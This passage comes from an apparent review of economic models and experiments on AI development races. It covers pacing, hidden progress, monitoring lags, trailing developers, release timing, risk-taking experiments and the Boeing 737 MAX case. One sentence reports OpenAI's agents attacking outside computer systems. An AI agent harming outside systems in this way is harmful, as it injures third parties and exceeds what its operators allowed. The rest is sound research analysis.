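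Faster detection moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. It makes stopping first less risky, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also shortens the wait for proof, which tempts firms to hold out for it and can break up a joint stop. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is 8.3 percent. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, the firms can still stop together, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race forever in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end a joint stop that had worked without it, while a larger improvement could make restraint possible again.

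Better detection can't fully replace trust. Even if every stop were visible immediately, a firm in this example would stop first only if it put the chance that its rival is rational above 4.7 percent. That threshold is low only because the firms are so patient. For the impatient firms with a hazard of 2.5, it is 38 percent. If those firms took an average of ten months to notice a stop (again counting one unit of time as ten years), the threshold would be 59 percent, and below it they would race in every equilibrium. So the most important number in an argument about going first may be the probability that the other firm would follow, which neither firm can measure.

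### When progress stays inside the company

The analysis so far assumes that a firm can see that its rival is still developing, or at least eventually learns that it has stopped. AI companies usually have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, so a rival may speed up without outsiders noticing. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to the pacing model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A firm's new capability now becomes public only after a fixed lag L, and produces no profit or danger until then. The firms start level, with their public systems exactly at the safety threshold.

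Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, but one secretly starts racing. Its first faster model comes out after a time L. The rival sees it and starts racing too, but its own faster models take another L to come out. During that second L, the cheat's public systems advance at full speed while the rival's advance at the safe speed g, which gives the cheat a lead of L(1 − g). Both firms have the same top speed, so the rival can never win that lead back.

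Fudenberg and Koh use B(L) for the value of cheating, measured from the moment the first faster model comes out. It adds the profits from the period in which only the cheat's public systems race to the profits from the endless race that follows. As an illustration, take the familiar settings of α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with a constant hazard of 0.9. During the first period, the cheat's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5, or 1.5, while discounting and danger reduce their expected value at rates of 3 and 0.9. The net rate of decline is 2.4. Once both firms race, it is 2.9, but the cheat's profits are exp(0.5L) times what they would be in a level race. Adding the two parts gives

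B(L) = 1/2.4 − exp(−2.4L) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an ordinary race. Its value rises towards 0.417 as the lag L grows. Pacing is worth 0.400, so cheating is worth more once the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of time. At that lag, the cheat gains a lead of about 0.30. Its profits are then 36 percent higher than in a level race, and its rival's are 46 percent lower.

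The longest lag at which pacing can continue depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. The same formula gives the values below, with one unit of time again taken as ten years in the last column.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag | Cheat's lead at that lag | Longest lag in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 years |
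| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 6 years |
| 1.0 or more | Any | – | Any |

Proposition 4 covers all these cases. Below a hazard of 0.5, the lower cut-off in the pacing model, firms can't sustain joint pacing at any lag. At 1.0, the upper cut-off, they can sustain it at every lag, because a firm that raced would lose more from the added danger than it gained from its lead, even if its rival never found out. Between these values, secrecy matters, especially where the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

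The calendar times are only as accurate as the choice of unit. If AI companies' profits grow faster than 10 percent a year in a race, as they surely do now, a unit is shorter than ten years and the tolerable lags are shorter too.

### What a developer that is already behind can expect

Most of these results assume equal starting positions. *Racing to Ruin* derives the floor, the ceiling, the overshoot and the zones of trust from a race between two identical firms, where a firm can fall behind only by stopping first. Proposition 4 also assumes a tie at the start. The numbers therefore can't be applied directly to a trailing developer.

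The rule for a firm whose rival has stopped for good is more general, because it depends only on where the two firms are now. In the example with market shares, suppose the trailing firm stops permanently and visibly at a capability of 2. A leader at 3 faces a hazard of 0.66 and a gain of 0.57, so it would stop at once. A leader at 2.5 faces a hazard of 0.54 and a gain of 0.68, so it would continue to 2.79. The trailing firm's restraint therefore ends the race if the hazard already exceeds the leader's gain from a bigger lead. Otherwise the leader continues, though perhaps not as far as it would with a rival close behind.

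This is at odds with the pacing model, in which a trailing firm that slows down makes the leader less willing to wait. The results differ because a rival that has merely slowed down can speed up again, while one that has stopped for good can never overtake the leader, so the leader can stop without losing its lead. A trailing developer that wants its restraint to influence the leader would therefore have to make that restraint hard to reverse, which is a lot to ask of a company that is already losing.

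In some situations, a trailing developer's restraint achieves nothing. A leader that can't see the restraint won't respond to it. One that thinks the danger is small will continue because progress still looks profitable, and one that intends to race whatever happens will benefit from having less competition. A firm that stops alone can also lose a lot. In the market-share example, it loses almost half of what it would have earned by racing to the ceiling.

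Gan examines how long a mutual pause can last when one country starts ahead of the other. Each country needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated. The pause holds as long as the follower would need at least 6.9 months. Growing computing power shortens the time needed to 6.9 months by month 18.9, after which the countries are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A strong follower's promise to pause is therefore more valuable to the leader but harder to rely on.

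### What outside evaluators could change

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator embedded in the company. This would shorten or remove L. A rival would then learn of a secret acceleration before it produced much of a lead, which would make accelerating secretly less tempting. An evaluator could also confirm that a trailing developer had slowed down once it caught up.

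Something like this has begun. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how fast they were progressing, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release. METR has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

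These assessments were designed to measure risk, not to police an agreement. The first covered February and March and appeared on 19 May, so a rival relying on it would have learned of a sudden acceleration between seven weeks and three and a half months late. That delay would be short enough for every row of the table above if a unit of time were ten years, but too long for the first row if profits in a race grew twice as fast. The assessment was also a pilot, and a company that meant to cheat could have waited until the evaluators had left. Continuous access of the kind Anthropic has promised would deal with this better.

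Evaluators could make matters worse in two ways. If rivals trust each other very little, getting news somewhat faster may only encourage each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. News of a competitor's progress can also prompt a developer to hurry. Ding finds that if a laboratory could also report dangers through a narrower confidential channel, its rivals would speed up less often after each public warning. An evaluator might similarly tell rivals whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, but not how capable its latest model was. In the pacing model, that would be enough to expose a cheat, provided that both firms had started level and the rivals believed the evaluator.

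## When does a trailing developer give up, or let the leader test the technology first?

A trailing developer may hold back even if it isn't concerned about safety. It may give up because it no longer expects to recover the cost of its research, or it may let the leader release the technology first and see what goes wrong. The first reason doesn't arise in Stafford and colleagues' game because research costs nothing, so even a developer too far behind to gamble keeps learning.

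### How a small lead can end a race

Economists have studied giving up mainly in patent races, where the winner takes a prize and the loser gets nothing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyses a race with a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It knows how far its rival had got by the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

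Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Trailing firm's position | What the leader does | What the trailing firm does | Value to leader | Value to trailing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 7 | 7 |
| One step behind | Takes two steps (70%) or one (30%) | Gives up (80%) or takes two steps (20%) | 17 | 0 |
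| Two or more steps behind | Takes one step | Gives up | 19 | 0 |

A firm that is two steps behind gives up even if the finish is still some way off. If it hurried, it would be at best one step behind in the next period, and that position is worth nothing on average. A bigger prize doesn't change this, because the leader will compete for it too.

When the trailing firm is one step behind, neither firm can settle on a fixed plan. If the trailing firm always gave up, the leader would save money by taking one step, and the trailing firm could then catch up by taking two. If the leader always took two steps, trying to catch up would waste money. So both firms choose at random, and the trailing firm wins only 3 percent of the time. When it competes, it goes at full speed, which fits the guess by Stafford and colleagues that effort peaks just before a developer drops out.

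A race is most wasteful when the firms are tied. If two firms are both six steps from the finish, they both go at full speed and together spend 18 on a prize worth 20, while a firm on its own would spend 6.

Once its rival has given up, the leader slows to a cheaper pace. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that any effect of competition is confined to the first stage. In their model, who wins depends not only on who is ahead but also on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it makes progress. A state that is slightly behind but cares much more about winning might therefore be the one that stays in the race.

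These models do not include the possibility of a disaster. If a leader that can take its time is also more careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, discouraging a rival makes the race safer.

### What keeps a trailing developer in the race

A trailing firm may give up even when luck could still let it win. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, discoveries are random, and a firm's chance of making one rises with its experience. Research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue until the end. If one firm has even a tiny head start, the other drops out immediately, although its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

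Research loses money at first, while a discovery is still unlikely. The leader is the first to gain enough experience that continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does. At that point the trailing firm would still expect a loss, so it would leave. Because it can foresee this, it leaves at the start and saves its money.

A trailing firm stays in the race only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. Research that happens in stages can give it that chance. If the firms first need a basic invention and then have to turn it into a product, a lucky trailing firm may make the invention first and take the lead. It may therefore compete for the invention even if it would have no hope in a race with only one stage.

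In the race with steps, hidden progress also allows leapfrogging, because the trailing firm can catch up before the leader notices. If the firms could check on each other twice as often, the largest gap at which the trailing firm still competed would halve. If each firm learned of the other's progress instantly, only firms that were level would compete. So the monitoring that makes a joint pause easier to sustain might also lead a trailing developer to quit, if its research is expensive and pays only at the end.

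Most races that involve chance fall between a fight to the finish and an immediate surrender. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap closes. Kassab and Xie (2025) found a similar pattern in a laboratory patent race, where tied players invested the most and followers the least.

AI research involves a lot of luck and secrecy, so a small lead is unlikely to make trailing developers give up. AI research also differs from a patent race in a more basic way, because a developer can profit from its progress long before anyone wins.

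### When small advances already pay

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes these profits in a model of a race between two states. In each period, a state can do research at a cost of 1, which may produce a small advance and may cause an accident that harms both states. A small advance earns a state α in every later period if only that state has it, or α/2 if both do. Any advance may be the breakthrough that ends the race, and nobody knows beforehand which one it will be.

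In one example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing an advance, and the accidents it may cause reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. A state with no hope of winning loses 1.25 on average, counting both research and accidents, for a 40 percent chance of an advance that the leader already has. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95, that advance is worth 9.5α, so research is worthwhile if α is above about 0.33. If α is lower, a state that falls far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. Stafford and Trager set α at 0.9 in this example, so the trailing state continues however far behind it is.

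A leader can still try to persuade the trailing state to leave the race by offering it technology. In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the leader shares one older advance whenever it makes a new one, and the trailing state does no research of its own. If either breaks the deal, they race. The trailing state gets a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested, and the leader no longer has to worry about the trailing state causing an accident or winning the race.

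With α at 0.9, both states accept the deal only if the gap is exactly two advances. At a gap of one, the trailing state prefers to race because it might win. At three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to give anything away. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks" effect. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the trailing state would take the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. If α is low enough, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, either because the trailing state drops out on its own or because the leader shares technology to avoid its rival's accidents.

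Offering the trailing state cash to stop research can fail where sharing technology works. A state that takes the cash falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The trailing state foresees this and refuses. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the trailing state can still credibly threaten to start racing again. The deal can also hold when the leader can't see whether the other side is doing research, because cheating may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents would do serious harm.

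The historical model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries without nuclear weapons to use nuclear power. By the end of 1966, the Americans and Soviets had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final 1968 text guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see a "Goldilocks gap" here, in which countries were close enough to the leaders to be worth making a deal with but far enough behind to accept it. Security guarantees also mattered. Some studies have found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

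Today's AI race probably has a high α. Stafford and Trager point out that AI research has immediate uses, from defence to grading homework. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where development is free and every step raises profits, no firm is ever discouraged. A trailing developer is therefore more likely to be discouraged into quitting if it is running out of money than if its second-best systems sell well.

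### Letting the leader go first

In the technology-sharing deal, the trailing state avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. A trailing developer can get some of the same benefit without a deal by waiting to see how the leader's release turns out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the choice of whether to wait, with two firms and two periods.

Each firm can release its technology in the first period or wait. A safe technology earns profits. An unsafe one causes a disaster in the period of its release, and the firm pays for part of the damage and then withdraws the technology. A firm that waits tests its technology privately. A safe technology always passes, but an unsafe one may pass too. The waiting firm also sees whether its rival's release was safe, which is evidence about its own technology because AI companies build their systems in similar ways and their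 risks are correlated. However, waiting can reduce the firm's market share, because a rival that released safely in the first period keeps more than half of the customers.

The simplest case is perfect correlation, where either both technologies are safe or neither is. Suppose a firm's rival is releasing now, and the technology has probability p of being unsafe. Suppose also that the whole market is worth 1 per period, a disaster costs the firms 10 in total, and the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market.

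- If the technology is safe, releasing now earns half the market in both periods, or 1 in total. Waiting earns 30 percent of the market in the second period only, or 0.3.
- If it is unsafe, releasing now costs the firm its half of the damage, or 5. Waiting costs nothing, because the firm sees the rival's disaster and stays out.

Releasing now therefore gains 0.7 if the technology is safe and loses 5 if it isn't. Doubling both numbers puts them in the paper's terms, and the firm releases if (1 − p) × 1.4 is greater than p × 10. It waits once p is above 1.4/11.4, or about 12 percent.

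These numbers are illustrative. The cut-off depends much more on how much the firms lose in a disaster than on the first-mover advantage. It would rise only to 15 percent if the first mover kept 90 percent of the market instead of 70, but to 58 percent if a disaster lost the firms 1 instead of 10.

The firms in this model are identical, so neither starts behind. A real trailing developer may have less to lose by waiting, because it can't get a first-mover advantage over a leader that has already released. Suppose it would get 30 percent of the market whenever it released, and would bear 30 percent of the damage if its product were unsafe. Releasing now would give it one extra period of sales, worth 0.3, but risk a loss of 3. The cut-off would fall to 9 percent.

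Learning makes the difference here. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two firms that learn nothing from each other and don't pay for the harm they cause. In the model, waiting only gives the firms time to improve their products, and a bigger first-mover advantage always makes them release earlier.

### Too early, too late, or neither

If each firm can learn from the other, both may prefer to go second. The quality of the private tests then largely determines whether competition leads to haste or delay. The table gives each firm's expected profit in two cases, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas with the same numbers as before.

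| First period | Tests catch 95% of unsafe technologies, p = 10.5% | Tests catch 75% of unsafe technologies, p = 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.37 each | 0.16 each |
| Neither releases | 0.40 each | 0.12 each |
| Only one releases | 0.47 for that firm, 0.27 for the other | 0.06 for that firm, 0.26 for the other |

With the good test, both firms would be better off if both tested first, but each gains by releasing early no matter what the other does, so both release too early. At a slightly higher risk, between about 11.2 and 12.3 percent, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out. Both firms releasing early and both waiting are then equilibria.

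With the weaker test, a real release would provide valuable information, and the firms would earn more in total if at least one went ahead. Neither firm does, because its rival would get most of the benefit. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry".

The third possibility is that competition makes no difference, because the risk is high enough that the firms wait whether they compete or coordinate. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the outcome shifts from premature release to too little entry and then to no distortion as the risk rises. In the general version of the model, they set the loss from a disaster equal to one period's profit. If the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, premature release can occur at risks between 50 and 58 percent and too little entry between 58 and 73 percent, depending on the tests and the correlation. Above that,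 all the firms wait. These percentages are high because the assumed loss is small.

"Too little" here means too little to maximize the firms' combined profits. If the disaster would harm the rest of society enough, and both periods matter equally, everyone else is better off if nobody releases in the first period, even if the delay reduces the firms' profits.

Similar technologies make a rival's release more informative, but they can also encourage haste. If a firm's technology is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm can expect competition in the second period and has more reason to win customers early.

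When the correlation is only partial, the waiting firm has to combine the outcome of its rival's release with the result of its own test. Suppose p is 12 percent, the correlation is 0.5 and the test catches 75 percent of unsafe technologies. If the firm's technology passes the test, its risk falls to 1.6 percent when the rival's release goes well, but rises to 24 percent, twice the initial risk, when the rival's release ends in disaster. If a disaster means a loss of 10, the firm would release in the first case and stay out in the second.

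### When the leader's disaster harms everyone

All of this assumes that the leader's failure does not harm a firm that waits. That may be reasonable when a faulty product leads to lawsuits and a recall, but not when a disaster ruins every competitor.

The next table changes this assumption in the example with perfect correlation. A developer that releases an unsafe technology still suffers a harm of 5, but it now suffers part of that harm even if it waits. In the second row, the harm is instead private and permanent, continuing at the same rate in the second period.

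| Kind of disaster | Developer waits if p is above |
|---|---|
| Private and reversible | 12% |
| Private and permanent | 7% |
| Half of the harm reaches a developer that waits | 22% |
| 80 percent of the harm reaches it | 41% |
| All of the harm reaches it | It never waits |

Permanence by itself favours waiting, because a developer that joins in can't undo its mistake. But it also makes the leader more cautious. A firm with no rival and no test would release a reversible technology at risks up to 17 percent, but an irreversible one only up to 9 percent. Choi and colleagues note that a release that can't be withdrawn has no value as an experiment. A trailing developer may therefore have no early release to learn from.

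Sharing the harm has the opposite effect. In the last row, the loss cancels out, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, so the developer has no reason to wait.

If the disaster destroys everyone, waiting to learn is pointless for another reason. A developer that survives to see the result can only learn that the leader's technology was safe, so it never gets the bad news that would have made it stay out. It could therefore have decided at the start what to do if the leader survived.

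The trailing developer may still have other good reasons to hold back. If one technology can be unsafe when the other is safe, a second release adds danger. With a risk of 12 percent each and a correlation of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 12 percent if only the leader releases and 17.3 percent if both do. If the trailing developer first uses a test that catches 75 percent of unsafe technologies, that chance falls to 13.3 percent. The reduction would be just as large if the developer never looked at the leader's results, because it comes entirely from the developer's own testing.

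Most real dangers fall between a product recall and extinction in severity. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, other companies were still there to learn from it. If serious disasters usually follow smaller accidents of this kind, a trailing developer can learn a lot by letting the leader go first. It learns less if the danger takes time to appear. Suppose an unsafe technology has an even chance of causing visible trouble in its first period. A quiet first period would lower a 12 percent risk only to about 6 percent, even if the two developers' technologies were certain to be either both safe or both unsafe.

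## Do people and companies that fall behind take more risks?

In theory, a trailing developer gambles if its system gives it a fair chance of winning and it would probably lose by waiting. This assumes the developer works out the odds and acts on them, which people often fail to do. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on real AI companies, so the most direct evidence comes from an online game in which paid participants act as companies racing to develop a technology.

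### Safe steps and faster ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced the underlying race in *To regulate or not*. Two developers must complete the same amount of development, and in every round each chooses a safe or an unsafe method. The unsafe method is s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but it may lead to a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. The chance of a setback is p for a developer that always chooses the unsafe method and p/2 for one that chooses it half the time.

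Han and colleagues simulate a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, rather than calculate the best one. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it and get it s times as fast, but each loses its share with probability p. Both are therefore better off being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, with the same speed and risk. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, unsafe development earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as safe development on average, so it spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

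If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for setback risk are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the unsafe method is better for both developers. Between the thresholds, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. In simulations with a setback risk of 60 percent, unsafe players take over when the race is short, while safe and copying players do better when it is long.

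None of these virtual players, including the copying ones, acts differently because it is behind, so the model can't show whether falling behind makes people reckless.

### The 2026 experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific and included 338 of them in their main regressions. Each participant played a company with one rival. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

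The company that had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. Players also earned points every round. If both were safe, they got 1 each, and if both were unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of losing it was a maximum risk multiplied by their share of unsafe choices. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing it all. Fernández Domingos and Han ran versions with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players stuck to one method, and how often people chose the unsafe method from the second round on.

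| Maximum risk | Points if both are always safe | Points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a separate gambling task to predict who would choose the unsafe method. But people behaved almost identically at both risk levels, and the gambling task did not predict their choices.

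The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results, and its participants chose the unsafe method more often. But the three versions ran on different dates, and 69 percent of the analysed participants in the 10 percent version were South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the regressions adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambles.

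### Falling behind or following the rival?

After these disappointing results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at what had happened just before each choice. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings are closer to hypotheses to test than to confirmed results.

The rival's last choice was the best predictor. In the fullest regression, an unsafe choice by the rival has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would have chosen the unsafe method half the time after a safe move by the rival would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an unsafe one. (This is for a player whose own last choice was safe.)

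The evidence about position is weaker. The coefficient for each step of lead is negative, which means that players who are further ahead are less likely to choose the unsafe method. This result is barely significant at the 5 percent level in the regression that controls for a player's first-round choice (−0.296, p = 0.048) and not significant in the one that doesn't (−0.238, p = 0.113).

Both numbers also apply only when both players were safe in the previous round. The regressions include interaction terms, which allow the effect of a lead to depend on what each player has just done. Adding the relevant terms gives the effect of one more step of lead in each situation:

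| Previous round | With first-round choice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

Players who had just been safe were more likely to turn unsafe when behind, while those who had just been unsafe were, if anything, more likely to stay unsafe when ahead. The statistical evidence is stronger for the interaction with the player's own last choice than for the effect of position itself (0.466, p = 0.011, and 0.448, p = 0.016). Since people chose the unsafe method more than half the time, the bottom two rows probably describe most of the decisions.

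The paper's title therefore overstates the result. In the simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position across all situations, players with a lead were slightly *more* likely to make unsafe choices, although neither estimate is significant at the 5 percent level. A more accurate title would say that people copy an unsafe rival, and that some careful players become less careful when they fall behind. The second effect is modest. After a round in which both players chose safely, being one step behind (having made two more safe choices than the rival) raises a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent.

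The effect of falling behind might be larger than these estimates. The only way to get ahead in this game is to be unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include many people who would have been unsafe whatever their position. That could hide a tendency for trailing players to take more risks. Controlling for the first-round choice removes part of the problem, and the estimated effect of position is stronger when the regression includes it. Giving some players a head start at random would be a better solution.

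The copying result has a similar weakness. The registered analysis used a different regression, which allows some pairs to be generally more unsafe than others. In that regression, the coefficients for the rival's last choice (0.282, p = 0.057) and for position (−0.286, p = 0.064) both narrowly miss significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the associations as causal.

An evolutionary model fitted to the data, with an added strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival, roughly reproduces the pattern across the three versions. But it fits best when the simulated players barely respond to what they earn. When they respond strongly, the model predicts almost no unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent, whereas real people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time.

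### A private setback

This game is a poor test of whether trailing AI developers would risk a catastrophe to catch up. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn more points each round by being unsafe, without expecting a setback. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, losing could even be the better result. Against a rival who was always unsafe, a player who started safe and then copied the rival would stay half a step behind, lose the race and earn an average of 16.6 points. A player who was unsafe from the first round would tie and earn an average of only 6.8 points.

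A setback also harmed only the player who caused it, so the experiment can't show whether people hold back to protect others or hurry because they fear the leader will cause an accident. Han and colleagues report that their zones stay the same when all the racers share the harm from a setback, but their virtual players only copy whatever earns more. It is still unknown how human volunteers would behave when they are behind and one player's mistake could ruin both, though an experiment to test this would not be hard to run.

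### Gamblers, lifters and football teams

Researchers outside AI have studied risk-taking in contests for much longer. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had two contestants each choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one contestant ahead. They found, in theory and in the laboratory, that the choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the contestants' risky strategies tend to succeed and fail together.

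A made-up example shows why this second condition matters. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, the safe strategy adds nothing, and the risky one adds a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. If only the trailing contestant gambles, it wins 31 percent of the time. If both gamble and their results are independent, it wins 36 percent of the time, so the leader is better off playing safe. But if both gambles would have the same result, a leader who copies the trailing contestant's gamble is certain to win. The trailing contestant may then do better to play safe and hope that the leader's gamble fails. If two AI companies use much the same methods, the leader may similarly be able to protect its lead by matching the trailing company's risks.

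Competition can make people reckless even when nobody has a head start. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10 percent of participants took no risk in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when they weren't told after each round what the winner had done.

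The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from weightlifting. Lifters get six attempts in a competition and must announce the weight before each one. A heavier weight earns a better score but is more likely to end in failure, so researchers can measure the risk a lifter intended to take separately from the result. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Its strictest comparisons are between the same athlete's attempts in the same competition, so differences in boldness between athletes can't be mistaken for an effect of trailing.

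Lifters took more risk as they fell from first place to sixth. In sixth place, they announced weights at least 1.8 kilograms heavier than they would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank below sixth place and disappeared after seventeenth. Risk-taking increased most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the medals end. Lifters seem to take extra risk when it could still win them something, much like the runners a little way behind in the comparison by Stafford and colleagues.

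At a given weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed than the same athlete in first. Genakos and Pagliero think leaders probably suffer from the pressure, since it is hard to believe that they try less. So a leader can choose cautiously and still fail more often than expected.

Other sports data don't show the same pattern. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* used a natural experiment with professional football teams that meet twice. It found no support for the usual theory that the team that is behind takes more risks in the second match because it has nothing to lose.

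### Spending more is not the same as risking more

Patent-race experiments measure how much players spend on research, and most players spend less when they are behind. Unlike the 2026 AI experiment, the one in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) gave some players a head start. Its 94 participants ran 470 races to 16 points, with starting gaps of zero, two or four points. Everyone who had a head start in one race started behind by the same gap in another. In each round, each of the two players could buy no research, a little or a lot, counted as an effort of 0, 1 or 2. If both bought some, each got an extra point from the other's work.

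Average effort was about 1.7 when players were tied, 1.5 when they were ahead and 0.9 when they were behind. In theory, a player two or more points behind should give up immediately, but many kept making an effort, although about 95 percent of those who started with a lead won. Kassab and Xie also summarise an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), in which stronger competition made tied players invest more and trailing players invest less.

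An older experiment found less of a difference. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader tries harder than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers who weren't far behind. The race also did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened, and Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support.

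These results are compatible with the weightlifting data, because effort costs money whether or not it succeeds, while a risky choice may have no downside unless it goes wrong. A lifter needs no extra effort to announce a heavier weight. In the AI race experiment, the unsafe method even earned more points per round. A company that is behind and short of money might therefore spend less on research and also take less care, and anyone who looked only at its budget would think it had dropped out of the race.

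### Boeing and the A320neo

We can't learn much about how a company acts with billions at stake from volunteers playing for a few pounds. Boeing's development of the 737 MAX is one of the best-documented cases of a large company hurrying to answer a rival. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering an entirely new aircraft in July 2011, when American Airlines, one of its most loyal customers, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. At the same time, American ordered 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched it the following month.

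The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, found that competition with the A320neo put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led to efforts to cut costs, stay on schedule and keep the production line moving. The effect of this pressure is clearest in pilot training. Boeing sold the aircraft on the promise that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. In 2013 Boeing employees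 discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training. By then, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

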